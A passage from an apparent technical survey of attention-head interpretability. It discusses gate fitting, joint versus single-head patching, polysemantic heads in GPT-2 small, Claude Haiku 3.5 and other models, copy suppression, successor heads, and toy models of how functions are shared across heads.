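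$$\mathcal{L}(G) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x;\, G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{\ell,h} \sigma^{-1}(G_{\ell,h})$$

where $G_{\ell,h}$ is the gate of head $h$ in layer $\ell$. The function $\sigma^{-1}$, a clipped inverse sigmoid, grows with the gate. A positive $\lambda$ nudges gates towards 1 and gives the fitted values $G^+$. A negative $\lambda$ nudges them towards 0 and gives $G^-$.

| Role | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Score |
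|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | high | high | $G^-$ |
| Interfering | low | low | $1 - G^+$ |
| Irrelevant | high | low | $G^+ (1 - G^-)$ |

A facilitating head stays on despite pressure to switch it off, an interfering head stays off despite pressure to switch it on, and an irrelevant head's gates follow the pressure. As a check, Nam and colleagues took the $G^+$ gates and switched heads on and off in order of their scores. Removing facilitating heads lowered the probability of the target text, removing interfering heads raised it, and removing irrelevant heads left it about the same.

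They applied the method to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. On grammar and common-sense questions, about 64% of heads counted as irrelevant (a score of at least 0.5) and about 26% as facilitating. On mathematics, 53% were facilitating. But these roles were far from stable. Nam and colleagues repeated each fit with ten random seeds, and the table gives the share of facilitating heads as a range over the four models:

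| Task | Facilitating with every seed | Facilitating with at least one seed |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 0.7–1.5% | 67.9–72.8% |
| Common sense | 3.0–18.7% | 56.6–75.4% |
| Mathematics | 18.3–38.3% | 74.4–81.1% |

Nam and colleagues conclude that a model contains many sets of heads that overlap little and are each sufficient for a task. Whether a head matters then depends on which others are active. A single fit can't establish that a head is irrelevant, since another fit may find a solution that relies on it.

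A variant of the method fits gates on five word tasks and tests them on a sixth. The gates are meant to keep a model's ability to follow written instructions while removing its ability to infer the same task from examples, or the reverse. When the sixth task was singular and plural nouns, gates fitted to keep learning from examples lowered accuracy on example prompts from 98% to 92% and accuracy on instructions from 98% to 0%. Gates fitted to keep instruction following lowered accuracy on example prompts to 0%, but also lowered accuracy on instructions to 21%. The two abilities therefore rely on partly different heads, at least for this task.

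The method identifies which heads matter, but not what they compute. It also shares a weakness with zero ablation, because closing a gate removes any constant part of the head's output that later layers need.

### Why one-at-a-time patching can miss an interaction

Gates fitted to a whole model do not show how two particular heads combine. The natural approach is to patch each head separately, but if one head feeds the other, even perfect measurements may leave the answer open. Consider a simplified connection from head A to head B, with one number, $a$ or $b$, for each head's output. Suppose that $b$ normally equals $a$, and that both are 0 on the clean prompt. Here are two hypotheses about the readout:

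$$Y_1 = a + b, \qquad Y_2 = a + b + a(b - a)$$

Patching A to 2 lets B recompute, so $b$ also becomes 2 and both hypotheses predict 4. Patching B to 3 leaves $a$ at 0, and both predict 3. The predictions match because the extra term is zero in every state these experiments can reach. Only patching both heads, with $a = 2$ and $b = 3$, separates the hypotheses, giving $Y_1 = 5$ and $Y_2 = 7$.

Kadu and colleagues work out which interactions one-at-a-time patching can miss when the readout is a polynomial in the heads' outputs. If the connections are linear (plus a constant), it cannot detect 30.0% of the dimensions of the space of cubic polynomials with two heads, and 71.4% with five. If the connection is a normalisation, only terms of degree five or higher can go completely undetected. If it is a softmax, no polynomial term goes completely undetected.

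These results assume idealised connections. In a trained network, B's recomputed output scatters around a line instead of lying exactly on it, so the hidden term is small rather than zero. Kadu and colleagues measured this term in 185 runs on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, using pairs of whole attention-layer outputs instead of single heads. In 171 of the runs, the mean square of the term was more than ten times larger when they patched both outputs together than when they patched them separately. This comparison measures how visible such an interaction would be if the model had one, but it isn't evidence that the model has one.

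A four-point test measures the interaction directly. Let $Y(u,v)$ be the readout with A's output set to $u$ and B's to $v$, and let 0 stand for a head's clean output:

$$T(u,v) = Y(u,v) - Y(u,0) - Y(0,v) + Y(0,0)$$

$T$ is zero if changing A does not alter B's effect. For $u = 2$ and $v = 3$, $T = 5 - 2 - 3 + 0 = 0$ under hypothesis $Y_1$ and $T = 7 - (-2) - 3 + 0 = 6$ under $Y_2$. Patching one component at a time gives $Y(0,v)$ and $Y(0,0)$, but it generally does not give $Y(u,v)$ or $Y(u,0)$, because B is recomputed whenever A changes.

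Kadu and colleagues found that a Name Mover's effect changed little on average when they varied it jointly with an S-Inhibition head. They paired four S-Inhibition heads with three Name Movers on three prompts and tested 256 joint settings in each run. Averaged over those settings, the Name Mover's effect changed by a median of 2.62% of its typical size. Individual settings could deviate more, with the largest deviation in a run typically 17.4% of the usual effect. In a preregistered replication with 24 new prompts, the average deviation stayed below both limits set in advance in all eight sentence templates.

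They still call the result exploratory because the replication's rules required every criterion to pass, and one did not. For that criterion, they had planned to compare these heads with early heads that have no known role in the task, but most of the early heads' interactions were too close to numerical noise to measure reliably.

The test also holds the Name Mover's output fixed, so it excludes the S-Inhibition heads' main influence, which is on where the Name Movers attend. The small deviation is therefore compatible with the much larger interactions that Vaidyanathan and colleagues found when later heads could recompute. For example, ablating S-Inhibition head 8.6 halved the harm done by negative head 10.7, from 1.25 to 0.62. Changing an upstream head may barely alter the effect of a fixed output, even though it changes the output that the later head actually produces.

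## Attention heads that do several unrelated things

What researchers can learn from ablating a head depends on how other components respond and on how many things the head does. Testing a polysemantic head on a single task can miss some of its functions. To find them, researchers have to examine the head on ordinary text and decide which of its behaviours are part of the same function.

### Three behaviours of one head

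In 2023, researchers studied how a small transformer with four attention layers and no MLPs completes Python documentation. They noticed that head 1.4 behaved in two ways within a single prompt. At some positions it attended to the tokens just before, and at others it acted as an induction head. To see what the head did elsewhere, they ran the model on 5,000 samples of web text and code from its training data. This gave about 5 million rows of the attention pattern, each showing where the head attended from one position. They assigned a row to a behaviour if that behaviour accounted for at least 95% of the pattern.

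The head most often attended to a few preceding tokens. In many other rows it was inactive, meaning it attended to the markers for the start and end of a text. A large share of rows fitted none of the definitions, though the head's behaviour in many of them was also consistent. For example, it often attended from an indented new line to an earlier line with deeper indentation.

To check that the model uses what the head reads, the researchers tested three behaviours by ablation. They wrote prompts with an obvious next token and, at the position where the behaviour occurs, forced the head to attend only to the start marker:

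| Behaviour | Prompts | Right token ranked first | Average probability of right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 120 | 93% → 25% | 0.28 → 0.09 |
| Attending to deeper indentation | 50 | 100% → 4% | 0.55 → 0.11 |
| Attending to preceding tokens | 50 | 100% → 80% | 0.87 → 0.40 |

The same ablation had little effect at other positions. It is also less artificial than most ablations, because the head already attends to that marker whenever it is inactive. These results are good evidence that all three behaviours matter to the model. They are weaker evidence that the behaviours are unrelated, because the researchers could not work out how the head's weights produce them, and two might share a mechanism.

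### Line widths, split words and split years

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for examining heads on ordinary text and applies it to Claude Haiku 3.5, a commercial model from Anthropic. Earlier work had found an early-layer head in this model that attends from one newline to the previous one and, together with character-counting heads in the layer before, computes the line's width.

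Luger and colleagues found that, on ordinary text, the head also attends between the pieces of a split word, for example from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". The model's tokenizer also splits every year from 1000 to 1999 in two, so 1776 becomes "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1".

They relied on three types of evidence, each of which can mislead in its own way.

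Researchers first identified the three behaviours from attention patterns, but these may be a single behaviour if tokens that look different to a reader produce similar activations in the head. An attention pattern can also suggest a function that has little effect on the model's performance. In *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) studied heads that attend from an ambiguous word in a translation to words that could resolve the ambiguity. One head in a model with 1.7 billion parameters attended strongly from the ambiguous word to its counterpart in the source sentence. When the researchers set this attention to values between 1% and 99%, accuracy didn't change significantly. They suspect that other heads attend to the same words and compensate for the loss.

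**Clusters of activations** can show whether the behaviours differ inside the head. Luger and colleagues collected the head's queries, keys and outputs for the token pairs with the largest outputs. They applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in the queries, keys and outputs.

Clusters in a PCA plot can mislead because PCA picks the directions along which the data vary most, whether or not the head uses them. Suppose a head's keys are $(5,1)$ for years and $(-5,1)$ for split words, and its query is always $(0,1)$. A plot of the keys shows two clear clusters, but both keys have a dot product of 1 with the query, so the difference doesn't affect where the head attends. The plot may also miss a difference that does matter, because the data vary too little in that direction.

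**Feature attributions** break a single attention score into contributions from interpretable features. If one writes the residual stream at position $i$ approximately as a sum of feature directions $u_a$ with strengths $f_a(i)$, the dot product of query and key becomes

$$q_i \cdot k_j \;\approx\; \sum_a \sum_b f_a(i)\, f_b(j)\; (W_Q u_a) \cdot (W_K u_b)$$

Each term pairs one feature at the position the head attends from with one at the position it attends to. When the input was a year, the leading pair was "the current token is" the three-digit ending and "the current token is 1". This fits the attention patterns and suggests a rule that covers every year from 1000 to 1999. But when Luger and colleagues varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. Neither the patterns nor the attributions had shown this limit. An attribution explains why the head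 attended in one example, so finding where the behaviour stops requires testing many inputs.

Luger and colleagues are "fairly confident" that the head is polysemantic. They say a more direct test would be to construct three separate heads, one for each behaviour, and check that together they reproduce the original. The evidence for this head has almost the opposite strengths and weaknesses to the evidence for head 1.4. There is good evidence that the behaviours are distinct inside the head, but no ablations measure how much each one matters to the model's predictions.

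### A survey of every head in GPT-2 small

Both of these heads attracted attention because of what researchers had already seen them do, so they say little about how common polysemantic heads are. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, examined all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each attention layer, which gave them a large set of features for the layer's combined output. Each feature has a direction $d_i$ made up of twelve blocks, one per head. They measured how strongly feature $i$ belongs to head $k$ by that block's share of the total length of the blocks:

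$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_{j=1}^{12} \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert}$$

For every head, Krzyzanowski took the ten features with the highest $h_{i,k}$, looked at the texts that activate them and judged whether they were related. An interim write-up of the survey gives the following breakdown:

| Judgement of the ten features | Heads | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All related (plausibly monosemantic) | 14 | 9.7% |
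| Related with one or two exceptions (mostly monosemantic) | 8 | 5.6% |
| Two clear groups | 4 | 2.8% |
| Anything else | 118 | 81.9% |

The write-up's summary reports 9% of heads as monosemantic, 5% as mostly monosemantic, and over 90% as performing several tasks. These shares add up to more than 100% because the eight mostly monosemantic heads are also included in the 90%. Only the 14 heads without any exception count as monosemantic, which leaves 130 of 144, or 90.3%. Counting the eight as monosemantic too would lower the polysemantic share to 84.7%.

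The published paper gives the figure as "at least 90%". Treating it as a lower bound is reasonable because ten features are a small sample, and a head whose ten strongest features are related may have other functions that rank lower. But the figure could also be too high. All ten features of head 5.10 track the topic of a text. The survey classed the head as polysemantic because some of the topics are unrelated, but acknowledges that it could be a single general "context" head. An autoencoder can also learn spurious features, which make a head look more varied than it is. One person applied a strict standard to reach the 90%, and a more lenient judge could arrive at a noticeably lower number.

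Kissane and colleagues checked one head, 10.2, without using the autoencoders. Its features suggested that it copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and also completes web addresses, for example after "pic.twitter.com/". They wrote synthetic prompts for each task and ablated the heads of layer 10 one at a time. On both tasks, ablating 10.2 increased the loss more than ablating any other head in the layer. It is hard to think of a single function that would cover both. For most of the other 129 heads, they relied on reading the features to judge whether the head does several unrelated things.

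The 14 plausibly monosemantic heads include 9.9, a Name Mover in the indirect object identification circuit. The survey describes it as copying tokens, usually names, and doing some induction. If that is right, the label Wang and colleagues gave it, based on 15 sentence templates, also describes its behavior on ordinary text fairly well.

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, reach a different conclusion about the same head from its weights alone. They multiply the embedding matrix, the head's OV circuit and the unembedding matrix. The product gives a score for how strongly the head would promote each vocabulary token if it attended to any given token. They test the head on known pairs, such as France and Paris, and say it "implements" a relation if, for at least 15% of the pairs, the second word is among the top-scoring outputs (usually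 the top ten) for the first. By this measure, the Name Movers and every other previously identified head they checked had additional functions.

The disagreement may arise partly because the weights show what a head would write if it attended to "France", even if it rarely does so on real text. The 15% threshold is also low enough to count weak tendencies as functions. The survey's ten features, by contrast, can miss the head's less prominent behavior. The evidence is therefore compatible with head 9.9 having one main function and several minor ones.

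### Copy suppression

The most thorough case for a head with one main function concerns head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, one of the two copy-suppressing heads in the circuit for indirect object identification. The researchers behind *Copy Suppression* looked at the 5% of predictions in ordinary web text where the head had the greatest effect, which account for half of its total reduction in loss. They counted a case as copy suppression if it met three conditions:

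- the model was already predicting an earlier token, which ranked among its ten most likely continuations before the head acted;
- the head attended to that token more than to all but at most one other;
- the token was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most.

In a sample of these predictions, 80% met all three.

To include the cases where the head matters less, they built a reduced version of the head that can do little except suppress copies. It reads only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, with means in place of what the head would take from the rest. From each of those tokens, it keeps only the part of the output that lowers the token's own logit. Let $\overline{D}_{\text{reduced}}$ be the average KL divergence from the original predictions when the reduced version replaces the head, and $\overline{D}_{\text{mean}}$ the divergence when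 the head's mean output does. Both count only the head's direct effect on the logits. The share of the head's effect that copy suppression explains is

$$1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{reduced}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{mean}}} = 76.9\%$$

Restricting only where the head reads from preserved 95.2% of the effect, and restricting only what it writes preserved 81.1%. On the 1% of predictions where the head matters most, the full restriction preserved 88.1%.

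The remaining 23.1% may exist only because the reduced version captures copy suppression too crudely. But the measure can't rule out a second function, because a behaviour that occurs on few tokens would hardly affect an average over all text. The experiment supports the claim that the head has one main role, and does so using ordinary text, on which most labels for heads have never been tested.

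### Selecting an answer

Luger and colleagues found a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that may also have one broad function. Earlier work had studied it on multiple-choice questions, where it attends to the correct answer and copies its label. The examples from ordinary text that activated the head most strongly were more varied and included no multiple-choice questions. The attention patterns gave only a vague idea of what the head was doing.

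Feature attributions were more informative, and showed the head doing something similar on multiple-choice questions, on a sentiment classification task and in a dialogue between two speakers. From a position where the model was about to produce relevant content, the head attended to content that other features had marked as relevant and copied it. However, the three examples involved entirely different features, so the head might have many separate functions that only look alike.

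PCA did not help decide this, because the activations formed one continuous cloud. Luger and colleagues instead multiplied the "correct answer" feature by the head's key weights and searched for other features that pointed in nearly the same direction after the same multiplication. The closest ones also represented relevant content, but in other contexts. These features are almost at right angles in the residual stream, so the head's own weights bring them together. When the researchers did the same with a year feature in the line-width head, all the closest features were about years.

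This is the best evidence that the answer-selection head treats different situations as instances of one thing. Luger and colleagues' "best guess" is that the head is monosemantic, but they are not fully convinced. They examined only a few examples, and "relevant content" is too vague to test against thousands of texts.

### Odd ones out

A third head in the same model is harder to classify, because its behaviour is much clearer on controlled prompts than on ordinary text. It mostly attends between places, people and teams, and Luger and colleagues found that it connects ones that don't belong together. For example, from "Madrid" it attended to Messi rather than Modrić, although only Modrić played for Real Madrid.

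Luger and colleagues tested an attention head on 185 sentences that say five cities are all in a certain country, although one is not. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any other city. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities point in somewhat similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17. After multiplication by the head's query and key weights, the similarity is −0.47, while for cities in other countries it is about zero. The head therefore attends less to cities that match the country, which the researchers call same-set suppression.

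On ordinary text the pattern is much less clear. In a passage about Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that position from the name of a Zambian charity. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08, as same-set suppression predicts. With other African countries the median was 0.27, higher than for Zambia but less than a third of the original value, so something besides the mismatch between countries must contribute.

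Other examples involved no places, or only places from the same region. Luger and colleagues conclude that they have isolated part of what the head does with places. A description can therefore cover only part of a head's behaviour, even within its main subject, despite a success rate of 98% on 185 sentences of one type.

### Successor heads

Successor heads raise the logit of the next item in an ordered sequence, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday". In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) found them in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. They tested each head by applying its OV circuit to tokens from eight kinds of sequence, including numbers, months and letters. A head qualifies if, for more than half of the tokens, the correct successor gets a higher logit than any other token in the sequence.

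The definition says nothing about what else the head does. Gould and colleagues therefore examined the strongest successor head in Pythia-1.4B on 128 random passages of 512 tokens, replacing its direct effect with the mean. Where the head helped the model, they found four behaviours:

- succession, as in "15" after "14";
- acronyms, such as "AP" after "access points";
- copying an earlier token;
- predicting a later item in a sequence that is not the next one, such as "third" after "first".

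Succession accounted for 38.2% of the head's total reduction in loss, and 28.7% came from cases that fitted none of the four categories.

Successor heads are therefore not clear examples of monosemantic heads, even though they recur across models and have a precise definition. However, some of the four behaviours may share a function. The head's OV circuit favours later items in a sequence over earlier ones, so one operation may produce both succession and the prediction of a later item. Acronyms are much harder to explain this way, and Gould and colleagues regarded the combination of succession and acronyms as the clearest case of polysemanticity then known in a language model.

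### When two behaviours count as unrelated

How many functions a head has depends partly on how finely one describes them. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) sorted the attention of all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on passages from novels into twelve operations. These were defined by where the attended token was, such as the previous token, an earlier copy of the current word, or the start of a sentence. The count excluded attention to tokens that heads attend to by default when they have nothing to contribute. Only one head devoted nearly all its attention to a single operation, while 1,005 spread theirs widely. For the median head, the most common operation received 23% of the attention. But when the twelve operations were merged into four families, 191 heads fell almost entirely within one family, reading from nearby tokens.

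Neither count measures functions directly. A head whose only function is to copy names will look mixed because it attends to them at many different distances, while a head that always attends to the previous token may look pure even if it uses that token for several purposes.

A description of a head can be too narrow, as "Negative Name Mover" was for head 10.7 in GPT-2 small. On repeated random tokens, the same head lowers the logit of the token that an induction head would predict, and other researchers had given heads that do this a different name. With both names and random tokens, the head suppresses a token that the model is about to copy, and 10.7 ranked first among the model's heads on measures of both behaviors. One description that covers both is better than two because it also predicts what the head will do on other texts.

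Descriptions can also be too broad. "Moves information from earlier tokens" is true of every attention head, so it can't be used to predict what a particular head does. Even two heads described as doing "induction" can behave differently. Kissane and colleagues found that head 5.5 of GPT-2 small responds to a single repeated token, whereas 5.1 usually responds only to two or more in a row. When they edited real examples with longer matches so that only one token still matched, the average attention of 5.1 to the token that induction would predict fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while that of 5.5 remained at 0.43.

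Two behaviours can reasonably be counted as one function if a single description of what the head attends to and what it writes correctly predicts both, and also predicts when the head will do neither. Copy suppression comes close to meeting this criterion. The answer-selection head does not meet it, because its description is too vague for any evidence to contradict. Digit copying and web-address completion in head 10.2 also don't count as one function, unless someone finds a description that covers both without also covering much that the head doesn't do.

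A head's weights can help show whether its behaviours are related when descriptions of them are not enough. If the query and key weights map features from two contexts close together, as in the answer-selection head, the head treats those features as similar. If the features remain far apart, as they do between years and the line-width head's other work, a description covering both would reflect only the researcher's interpretation.

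The same question arises for what Maka and colleagues call general-purpose heads. When they forced each head to place 99% of its attention on chosen words, some heads improved translation for several grammatical problems and languages. They infer that these heads write information useful for more than one task, which would fit a single broad function. But the heads may normally attend to those words much less, so the experiment shows what a head could contribute, which may differ from its usual contribution.

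Whether a head has one broad function or several narrow ones matters less for interpreting an ablation than for predicting what the head will do on a new kind of text. Even if the answer-selection head has a single function, ablating it would disturb dialogues and sentiment classification as well as multiple-choice questions. A label taken from one of these tasks would be wrong in either case. But we would have a basis for predicting the head's behavior on new text only if it has a single function.

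### Does polysemanticity grow with model size?

Kadem and Zheng write that polysemanticity "appears to increase with model scale" because larger models pack more functions into each head. They cite no measurement. The closest one available comes from Elhelo and Geva, who tested six models for 20 relations in four categories: knowledge, language, translation and simple algorithms such as finding a word's first letter. Among the heads that implemented at least one relation, they counted those with relations from more than one category:

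| Model | Parameters | Heads with several categories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 38% |
| Phi-2 | 2.7 billion | 29% |
| Pythia | 6.9 billion | 20% |
| Pythia | 12 billion | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 11% |

Elhelo and Geva conclude that the share generally decreases with size, and they treat the smaller Llama model as an exception, perhaps because its heads share keys and values in groups. But the decline may not be due to size, because in the table the share is the same at both sizes within each family that has two. The whole decline occurs between families, which also differ in architecture, vocabulary and training data. The number of heads doesn't explain it either, since GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads and the smaller Pythia model has 1,024.

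The measurement could miss an increase in polysemantic heads because it covers only relations between pairs of single tokens and ignores where a head attends. A larger model might also have many functions that are not on the list of 20. So the data neither support nor refute Kadem and Zheng's claim that larger models have more polysemantic heads.

*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) compares heads that help resolve ambiguous words in models of 14 million and 410 million parameters. Changing the ambiguous word's position or part of speech disrupted the heads in the smaller model much more than those in the larger model. The smaller model's heads may perform some simpler operation that happens to help with ambiguity, while the larger model's heads are better candidates for a general function. If heads become more general as models grow, a survey that counts separate behaviours could wrongly show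 an increase in polysemanticity.

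## Functions packed into one head or spread over many

A polysemantic head, one that does several unrelated things, may contain each function in full, or it may contain only parts of functions that are spread over several heads. One possible explanation of polysemanticity is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are only nearly perpendicular. Polysemanticity and superposition almost always occur together in neurons, but a head can be polysemantic without superposition.

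### What one unit can keep apart

An MLP neuron computes a single number and writes it along a fixed direction $w$. If it outputs 2 for French text and for open brackets, it adds the same vector, $2w$, in both cases. Later components need some other signal to tell the cases apart, usually from neurons that respond to only one of them. Luger and colleagues call this superposition by definition.

There are exceptions, at least in unusual models. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a neuron in a one-layer model that responded to "it's", "and/" and "many of". No other neuron distinguished these cases, and the model used the rest of the residual stream to tell them apart. In another model, a neuron had low values for personal pronouns, which led the model to predict "was", and a high value for the "m" in "diplomacy", which led it to predict "acy". Training had forced both models to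 keep most neurons inactive.

A head's output has many dimensions, 64 in GPT-2 small. Suppose that a head performs two functions with strengths $s_1$ and $s_2$ and writes them along the unit vectors $d_1$ and $d_2$. A later component that reads along $d_1$ gets

$$d_1 \cdot h = d_1 \cdot (s_1 d_1 + s_2 d_2) = s_1 + s_2\,(d_1 \cdot d_2)$$

If the directions are perpendicular, say $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the component along the first equals $s_1$ exactly, regardless of the head's other function. The head is polysemantic, but no other heads are needed to separate its two functions.

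If $d_2$ is instead $(0.6, 0.8)$ and only the second function is active, with strength 1, the component is 0.6, as if the first function were partly active. Another head could correct this by writing $(-0.6, 0)$ at the same time, which leaves $(0, 0.8)$. The second function would then be spread over two heads, and neither head's output alone would show it correctly.

The model could also avoid the problem without a second head. If the later component reads along $(1, -0.75)$, it gets 1 from $d_1$ and 0 from $d_2$. Interference is unavoidable only when there are more functions than dimensions. With three different directions in a plane, no useful reading direction is perpendicular to two of them, so every component that reads from the plane picks up some interference. This may do little harm if the functions are rarely active together.

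Luger and colleagues have not determined whether the line-width head in Claude Haiku 3.5 involves superposition. Counting its three behaviours would not answer this, because one function can take up many dimensions. For example, a head that copies names has to write a distinguishable vector for each name.

*Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) points out that a head can also recognise more kinds of match than its QK circuit has dimensions if it encodes each match as a combination of a few directions. It reports such an encoding in head 3.0 of GPT-2, a Duplicate Token head.

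In *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, Adler (2025) explains why crowding favours many small heads. Suppose each item in a vocabulary must attend to exactly one other item. In the simplest construction, every target has a random key of $d_k$ entries, each $+1$ or $-1$, and an item's query equals its target's key. The query's dot product with the correct key is then $d_k$, while its dot product with a wrong key is a sum of random signs with a typical size of $\sqrt{d_k}$, or about 8 compared with 64 when $d_k = 64$.

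If the model has fewer dimensions than items, the items' embeddings also overlap, and each relation stored in a head adds noise to the others. Dividing the same total key width among more heads puts fewer relations in each and reduces the noise. Adler observed this advantage in trained one-layer models, including a full transformer block with GPT-2's embeddings. This favors dividing relations among heads, but it doesn't require splitting any single relation across several heads.

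### A rule that one head cannot implement

To test whether training spreads functions over several heads, researchers have built toy models, networks small enough to analyse completely. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) describes one-layer transformers trained on random tokens in which certain patterns occurred more often than they would by chance. Each pattern was a skip-trigram, in which token C follows token B if token A appeared earlier.

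Skip-trigrams that share their earlier token, such as "0 … 1 → 4" and "0 … 2 → 5", are the difficult case for a single head. Anthropic calls these OV-incoherent. A head that attends to "0" writes the same vector whether the current token is 1 or 2, because its OV circuit receives only the attended token. It therefore cannot favour 4 after 1 and 5 after 2.

Several heads can do more together. Suppose the model must also learn "0 … 3 → 6". Head P attends to "0" when the current token is 1 or 3, and head Q does so when it is 2 or 3. Their contributions to the logits of the three possible answers could be:

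| Current token | Heads attending to "0" | Logit of 4 | Logit of 5 | Logit of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | 3 | −3 | 2 |
| 2 | Q | −3 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | P and Q | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Heads P and Q together implement three rules. P alone favours 4, Q alone favours 5, and the rule for 6 exists only in their sum. In Anthropic's trained models, when there were more such rules than heads, at least two heads shared each rule. Anthropic concluded that studying a single head in isolation can give a misleading picture of its role.

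Two months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) cast doubt on this interpretation. A simpler model with two heads turned out to handle a large number of these rules with no error at all. One head attends to the current token $t$ and writes a vector $v_t$, which raises the right answer as if "0" had appeared. The other head attends to "0" if it is there and writes nothing. If "0" is absent, it attends to the current token and writes $-v_t$:

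$$\text{"0" present:}\quad v_t + 0 = v_t \qquad\qquad \text{"0" absent:}\quad v_t - v_t = 0$$

Together the heads compute "if 0 has appeared, predict the answer for $t$". Each head has a role that fits in one sentence, and adding more rules doesn't require more heads. The earlier comparison of the number of rules with the number of heads assumed that the model stores a list of skip-trigrams, but it doesn't need to. Anthropic was no longer certain that "attention head superposition" was the best description. Trained models separate the two roles less neatly, dividing the rules between the heads so that each head plays both roles for a different subset.

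### Separating the heads again

Other researchers used the same task to test a way of undoing such mixtures. They trained a replacement layer, called a gated attention block, to reproduce the original layer's outputs. The block has twice as many heads as the original layer. For every pair of token positions, each head has a gate between 0 and 1 that multiplies its attention from one position to the other.

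Training penalises gates when several heads open them for the same pair of positions. The penalty, an $L_{0.6}$ norm across heads, makes sharing expensive. For gate values $g_1, g_2, \ldots$ it is

$$\Big(\sum_h g_h^{0.6}\Big)^{1/0.6}$$

One fully open gate costs 1, while two half-open gates cost about 1.6.

Researchers built an eight-head replacement for a four-head model that had learned five skip-trigrams. In the original model, four of the rules each depended on a single head, and the fifth, "0 … 4 → 9", depended on all four heads. In the replacement, each rule depended on a single head, and the model still ranked the right answer first when the researchers zeroed any combination of the other heads.

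The block was designed for heads in one layer that attend between the same positions, and the researchers did not test it on language models. They also did not work out how the original four heads produced their answers. If those heads used something like Anthropic's conditional, the replacement turned one algorithm into a list of separate rules. Those rules would describe the layer's outputs in a readable form, but not how the original layer computed them.

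### When the answer depends on two earlier tokens

In another toy model, also from 2023, two heads cooperate for a different reason. Each input is a sequence of integers ending in 0, with two signal tokens from 1 to 4, possibly identical, placed among irrelevant tokens earlier in the sequence. The model must identify which of the ten possible unordered pairs appears. The researchers called the task OV-coherent because the current token is always 0, so the conflict in Anthropic's task doesn't arise. The task is difficult because what a head should write after attending to one signal token depends on the other.

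A trained model with two heads and no MLP solved the task perfectly. Each head had a fixed order of preference and attended only to the most preferred token present:

- Head 0 preferred 2, then 3, then 4, then 1.
- Head 1 preferred 1, then 4, then 3, then 2.

Because the orders are reversed, the heads attend to different tokens whenever the pair contains two different tokens. The token a head attends to can also provide information about tokens it does not attend to. For example, if head 0 attends to 3, there is no 2 in the sequence, so the head need not raise the pair (2, 3).

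Suppose the sequence contains 3 and 4. Head 0 attends to 3 and raises (3, 3), (3, 4) and (1, 3). Head 1 attends to 4 and raises (4, 4), (3, 4) and (2, 4). The only pair that both heads raise is (3, 4). Neither head identifies that pair alone, and to explain why a head raises its particular pairs, one must know its order of preference.

But one head is enough for this task if it has at least four dimensions. It can attend equally to both signal tokens, and each token can add 3 to the score of the pair made of that token twice and 2 to the score of every other pair that contains it. If the signal tokens are 3 and 4, the correct pair scores 4 and no other pair scores more than 3. If both are 3, the correct pair scores 6 and no other pair scores more than 4. Each head in the trained model had five dimensions, so a lack of dimensions did not force the model to use both heads.

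One of the researchers later accepted that interference between heads isn't enough to establish superposition. This objection is weaker when each head has only one dimension, a case in which the pair also solved the task. The researchers had hoped to study combinations of Name Movers in GPT-2 small. They turned to a toy model because the GPT-2 task seemed simple enough to involve a single function, moving names, but complicated enough to contain hidden ones.

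### Five functions in two heads

Anthropic's 2024 update contains the toy model that most resembles superposition of features. It starts with five "true" heads, each with a random attention pattern $A_f$ and OV matrix $W_f$, and trains a model to imitate their summed output with only two heads. The model learns how strongly each true head $f$ contributes to each of its own two heads, which gives a vector $m_f$ with two entries. It uses these weights to mix both the attention patterns and the OV matrices. Before a final ReLU, its output on a residual stream $X$, with one column per token, is

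$$\sum_{f}\sum_{g} (m_f \cdot m_g)\; W_g X A_f^{\top}$$

Perfect imitation requires $m_f \cdot m_g$ to be 1 when $f = g$ and 0 otherwise. Five vectors in a plane cannot all be perpendicular to one another, so some terms combine the attention pattern of one true head with the OV matrix of another. In a regular pentagon of unit vectors, for instance, the dot products between different vectors are 0.31 and −0.81.

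The trained vectors formed a geometric pattern much like those known from feature superposition. The pattern appeared when the OV matrices consisted mostly of zeros, but Anthropic usually did not see it when they were dense. This model does have more functions than heads. But it receives the five attention patterns as inputs and adds them up, while a real head has to compute its pattern from queries and keys through a softmax and cannot have negative attention weights. Luger and colleagues doubt more generally whether the existing toy models, including Anthropic's, capture anything that happens in real heads.

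### Independent computations that share heads

Experiments on toy tasks, using models with too few heads, suggest that models mix functions because they lack space. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (ICML 2026) shows that heads can share independent computations even when the model represents their results in perpendicular subspaces. Its experiments used transformers trained on factored processes, in which several hidden processes run in parallel and jointly determine each token.

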